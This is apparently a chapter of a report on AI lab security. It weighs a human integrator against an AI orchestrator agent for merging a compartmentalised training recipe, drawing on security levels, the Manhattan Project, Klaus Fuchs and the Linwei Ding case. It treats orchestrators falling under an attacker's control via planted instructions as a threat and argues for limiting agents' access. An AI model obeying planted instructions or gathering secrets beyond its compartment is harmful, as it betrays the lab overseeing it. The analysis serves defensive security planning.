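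The September 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. Over 11 days, Anthropic's agents proved almost two theorems a minute, day and night. No person could have merged them at that speed. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally gave the agents instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", which are quoted in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. According to Anthropic's timeline, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

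Peng therefore acted more like a manager who gets briefings than an integrator. The most important human decision may have come earlier, when the team moved the agents to Prove2Me after the first attempts failed. In the November experiment, the agents worked without a researcher's direction. Martin mentions only 19 automatic messages that told the lead agent how much time was left and encouraged it to continue.

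A training recipe needs far fewer merges than that proof. Suppose the researcher in the 12-component project takes half an hour to read a handoff and decide what to do. If each of the 12 workers reports once a day, this takes six hours, a full but possible day's work. If each reports three times a day, it takes 18 hours, and the researcher has to skim, let the workers wait or ask an agent for help. Human merging therefore suits projects where each experiment runs for days. When experiments take minutes, the researcher will be under constant pressure to switch to approval or briefing, and the agents' exposure will rise without anyone deciding that it should.

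### Dr. Chen asks about another team's recipe

A laboratory may also want to limit what each person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain how, using the example of an invented company, FrontierOrg, whose training team has found a way to train models with much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses the training data. To decide what to collect next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

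With only ordinary security, she could open the training team's files and read the full recipe, and so could anybody who stole her password. The four higher security levels restrict how she gets her answer:

| Level | Who handles her request | How the answer reaches her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader | The leader shares a summary |
| 3 | The owner of the training compartment | A researcher in the compartment writes a sanitised summary and sends it through a logged channel |
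| 4 | Two authorised members of the compartment | The summary carries a hidden mark unique to her copy, and a secure system re-encrypts it for her compartment |
| 5 | An office whose staff can't see technical content | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it travels on a removable drive |

At level 2, the separation depends on managers' judgement and the company's habits. At level 3, the two teams work in formal compartments with the codewords ALPINE and SUMMIT, and software enforces the boundary. Because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the transfer also sets off an alert. At level 4, the operating system tracks any document Dr. Chen writes using the summary, so that the summary's restrictions also apply to that document. At level 5, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE.

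Dr. Chen never needs the full recipe, because her question is narrow and somebody who knows the recipe can answer it. She learns much the same thing at level 2 as at level 5, but the higher levels make it harder for her, or for an attacker who has broken into her team's systems, to learn anything more. The answer is still sensitive, because how efficiency depends on data is one of the dependencies that make up a recipe.

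An integrator's questions are much less predictable. If a run becomes unstable, the cause may lie in a detail that nobody thought to include in a summary, and every further question has to go through the same procedure. If each exchange took two days at level 5, a researcher who needed five exchanges to find the problem would spend ten days on questions that an orchestrator with open access could answer in minutes.

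The example also leaves the complete training recipe inside ALPINE. The wall keeps the data team from seeing the recipe but doesn't divide it among the people in ALPINE, and someone there has to know it well enough to decide what can safely go into the summary.

Having one person integrate everything conflicts with the stricter levels. From level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to prevent any single insider from getting a complete set of insights. Their level 5 rule confines staff in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment or a group of closely related ones. They concede that this is particularly difficult in AI research, because researchers often need to integrate insights from several areas. They advise organising the work so that few people need more than one compartment.

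That advice helps if the areas are nearly independent. If they aren't, a laboratory could put them all in one compartment, but everybody who worked there could then learn most of the recipe. The laboratory might also be tempted to follow the rule for staff but let an AI agent read every compartment and answer people's questions. No employee would then know too much, but the agent would have the full recipe. A laboratory that limits its people this strictly should apply the same limit to each instance of an AI agent.

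The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about measures that make research slower or collaboration harder. Supporters of strict security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and critics that the threat was real, but they differed over whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular organisation. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, while four were security engineers and four had led security teams. The group was therefore better placed to judge how well a restriction would stop a spy than how much it would slow research.

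### Need-to-know at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced the same conflict during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, let nobody travel between sites without his permission. Workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew about the entire project.

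Groves was a human integrator, but mostly of logistical rather than technical information. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. He had to know which factory was behind schedule and what another site was waiting for, but he didn't have to be able to calculate how an explosion would compress a ball of plutonium.

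Scientists combined the technical work mainly at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. They were used to exchanging ideas freely and resisted Groves's rules. Their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that weekly colloquia and other discussions were essential for solving difficult problems. As a result, the laboratory was fairly open even though the wider project was very closed.

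The plutonium bomb was the kind of problem Oppenheimer had in mind. The laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the production reactors would start its chain reaction too early for this to work. The alternative was implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Theorists, metallurgists and explosives experts had to solve it together, because a change in one part of the design affected the others. Keeping them apart would have delayed the work, and Groves was under orders to finish as early as possible and to save even a single day where he could.

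The openness also helped Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British team, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. He first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and could report on that process in detail. But he said in 1950 that he had understood the scale of the American programme and the importance of plutonium only after moving to Los Alamos in August 1944.

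At Los Alamos he joined the Theoretical Division and worked on implosion. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave his courier, Harry Gold, a description of the plutonium bomb, including a sketch and the bomb's main dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who was also helping the Soviets, could supply only much rougher sketches of parts he knew from the workshop.

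The colloquia only partly explain what Fuchs gave away. His own job was to understand implosion, so he would have needed much of that information under almost any rule. When he moved from New York to Los Alamos, his work changed as well as the openness around him. A stricter laboratory might have kept some details from him, but probably not the main idea.

The lesson for an AI laboratory is that isolating a group of closely related problems from the rest of the work can succeed tolerably well, but keeping the problems within the group separate is harder. Data and optimisation researchers might therefore belong in the same group, as the metallurgists and explosives experts did. The laboratory would then have to choose the group's members very carefully, because an outsider who recruited one of them could learn everything the group knows.

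### Recruiting the person who knows

The experts at the RAND workshop considered human intelligence the most serious category of threat. This means getting information from people, for example by bribing or blackmailing them, placing a spy among job applicants, or drawing out secrets in a friendly conversation. The experts rated these methods highly feasible for every level of attacker, from an amateur with a budget of $1,000 to a state operation that might cost $1 billion. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence, which may have influenced the discussion, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report overwhelming agreement that insiders and recruitment are primary risks.

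Linwei Ding's case shows how much an ordinary employee can take without being an integrator. Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. They covered the infrastructure for training large models rather than a training recipe like the one in the running example.

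Prosecutors said the thefts began while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He later started his own AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

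In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the theft verdict but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that he is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

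Ding's case gives only limited support to the common assumption that an employee is safer than an AI agent because the law can punish an employee. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the uploads began, and his sentence was short. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which may help to explain the sentence. But even a disorganised thief was able to collect material for nearly a year, and a more careful one might never have come to court.

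Accountability has some practical value before a trial. A laboratory can interview a researcher, check unusual downloads and ask questions when somebody plans to leave. Ding copied the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises companies to watch valuable employees more closely when they are interviewing elsewhere or seem likely to resign, and to require sworn statements from them when they leave. These measures make theft riskier, but employees still leave with what they remember.

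### Choosing between a person and an orchestrator

Human merging protects the full recipe better than an ordinary orchestrator if the person is less likely to give it away than the orchestrator is to be under an attacker's control. There are some reasons to expect this. A laboratory can vet one researcher more thoroughly than it can test a model against every possible planted instruction. An attack that works on one instance may work on thousands, whereas researchers may respond differently to the same bribe. Unlike an instance, a person also has to copy a long data pipeline to give it away in full.

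On the other hand, the risk from an instance can end with the project, provided that the laboratory erases its context and logs. The researcher still knows the recipe. Suppose each of the four periods lasts a month, and the researcher has only a 0.1% chance per month of giving the recipe away, a tenth of the orchestrator's risk. During the project, that adds up to 0.4%, compared with 3.9% for the orchestrator. But if the recipe stays valuable for two more years, the researcher's risk covers 28 months and grows to

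1 − 0.999²⁸ ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8%. With these invented numbers, most of the person's advantage disappears after the research is finished. It lasts longer for a recipe that will soon be obsolete, or one made up mostly of long pipelines that nobody could remember. A compact idea with a long shelf life is the worst thing to entrust to somebody who might change jobs.

But if the researcher would know the recipe in either case, the laboratory has to accept the 2.8% anyway, and human merging avoids adding the orchestrator's 3.9% to it.

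The recipe could be split between two people, with one merging data and optimisation and the other architecture and post-training, so that each held six of the 12 components. If each had the orchestrator's 3.9% risk and the two were independent, the chance of losing all 12 components would fall to about 0.16%, but the chance of losing at least half would rise to 7.7%. Two colleagues aren't really independent, since they may share a manager, a grievance or a group of friends, and one could recruit the other.

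They would also have to merge their halves of the recipe. If a new architecture made the learning-rate schedule unstable, neither could find the cause alone. They could exchange sanitised summaries, as in Dr. Chen's case, but might leave out the detail that mattered. They could also meet and compare everything, which would solve the problem quickly, but each would then know the whole recipe, and after a few such meetings the split would be mostly nominal.

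A two-person access rule sounds similar but works differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from level 4, highly sensitive insights be accessible only to two people acting together or to a team. This makes it harder for one person to copy files secretly, but both people see what they open. If two integrators read the whole recipe under this rule, a rival has two people it could recruit instead of one.

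If software merged the five components that have reliable automatic checks, as in the earlier example, the researcher would read for three and a half hours a day instead of six and would no longer be a full holder. The seven remaining components affect one another, so they most need human judgement and are the hardest to divide between two people.
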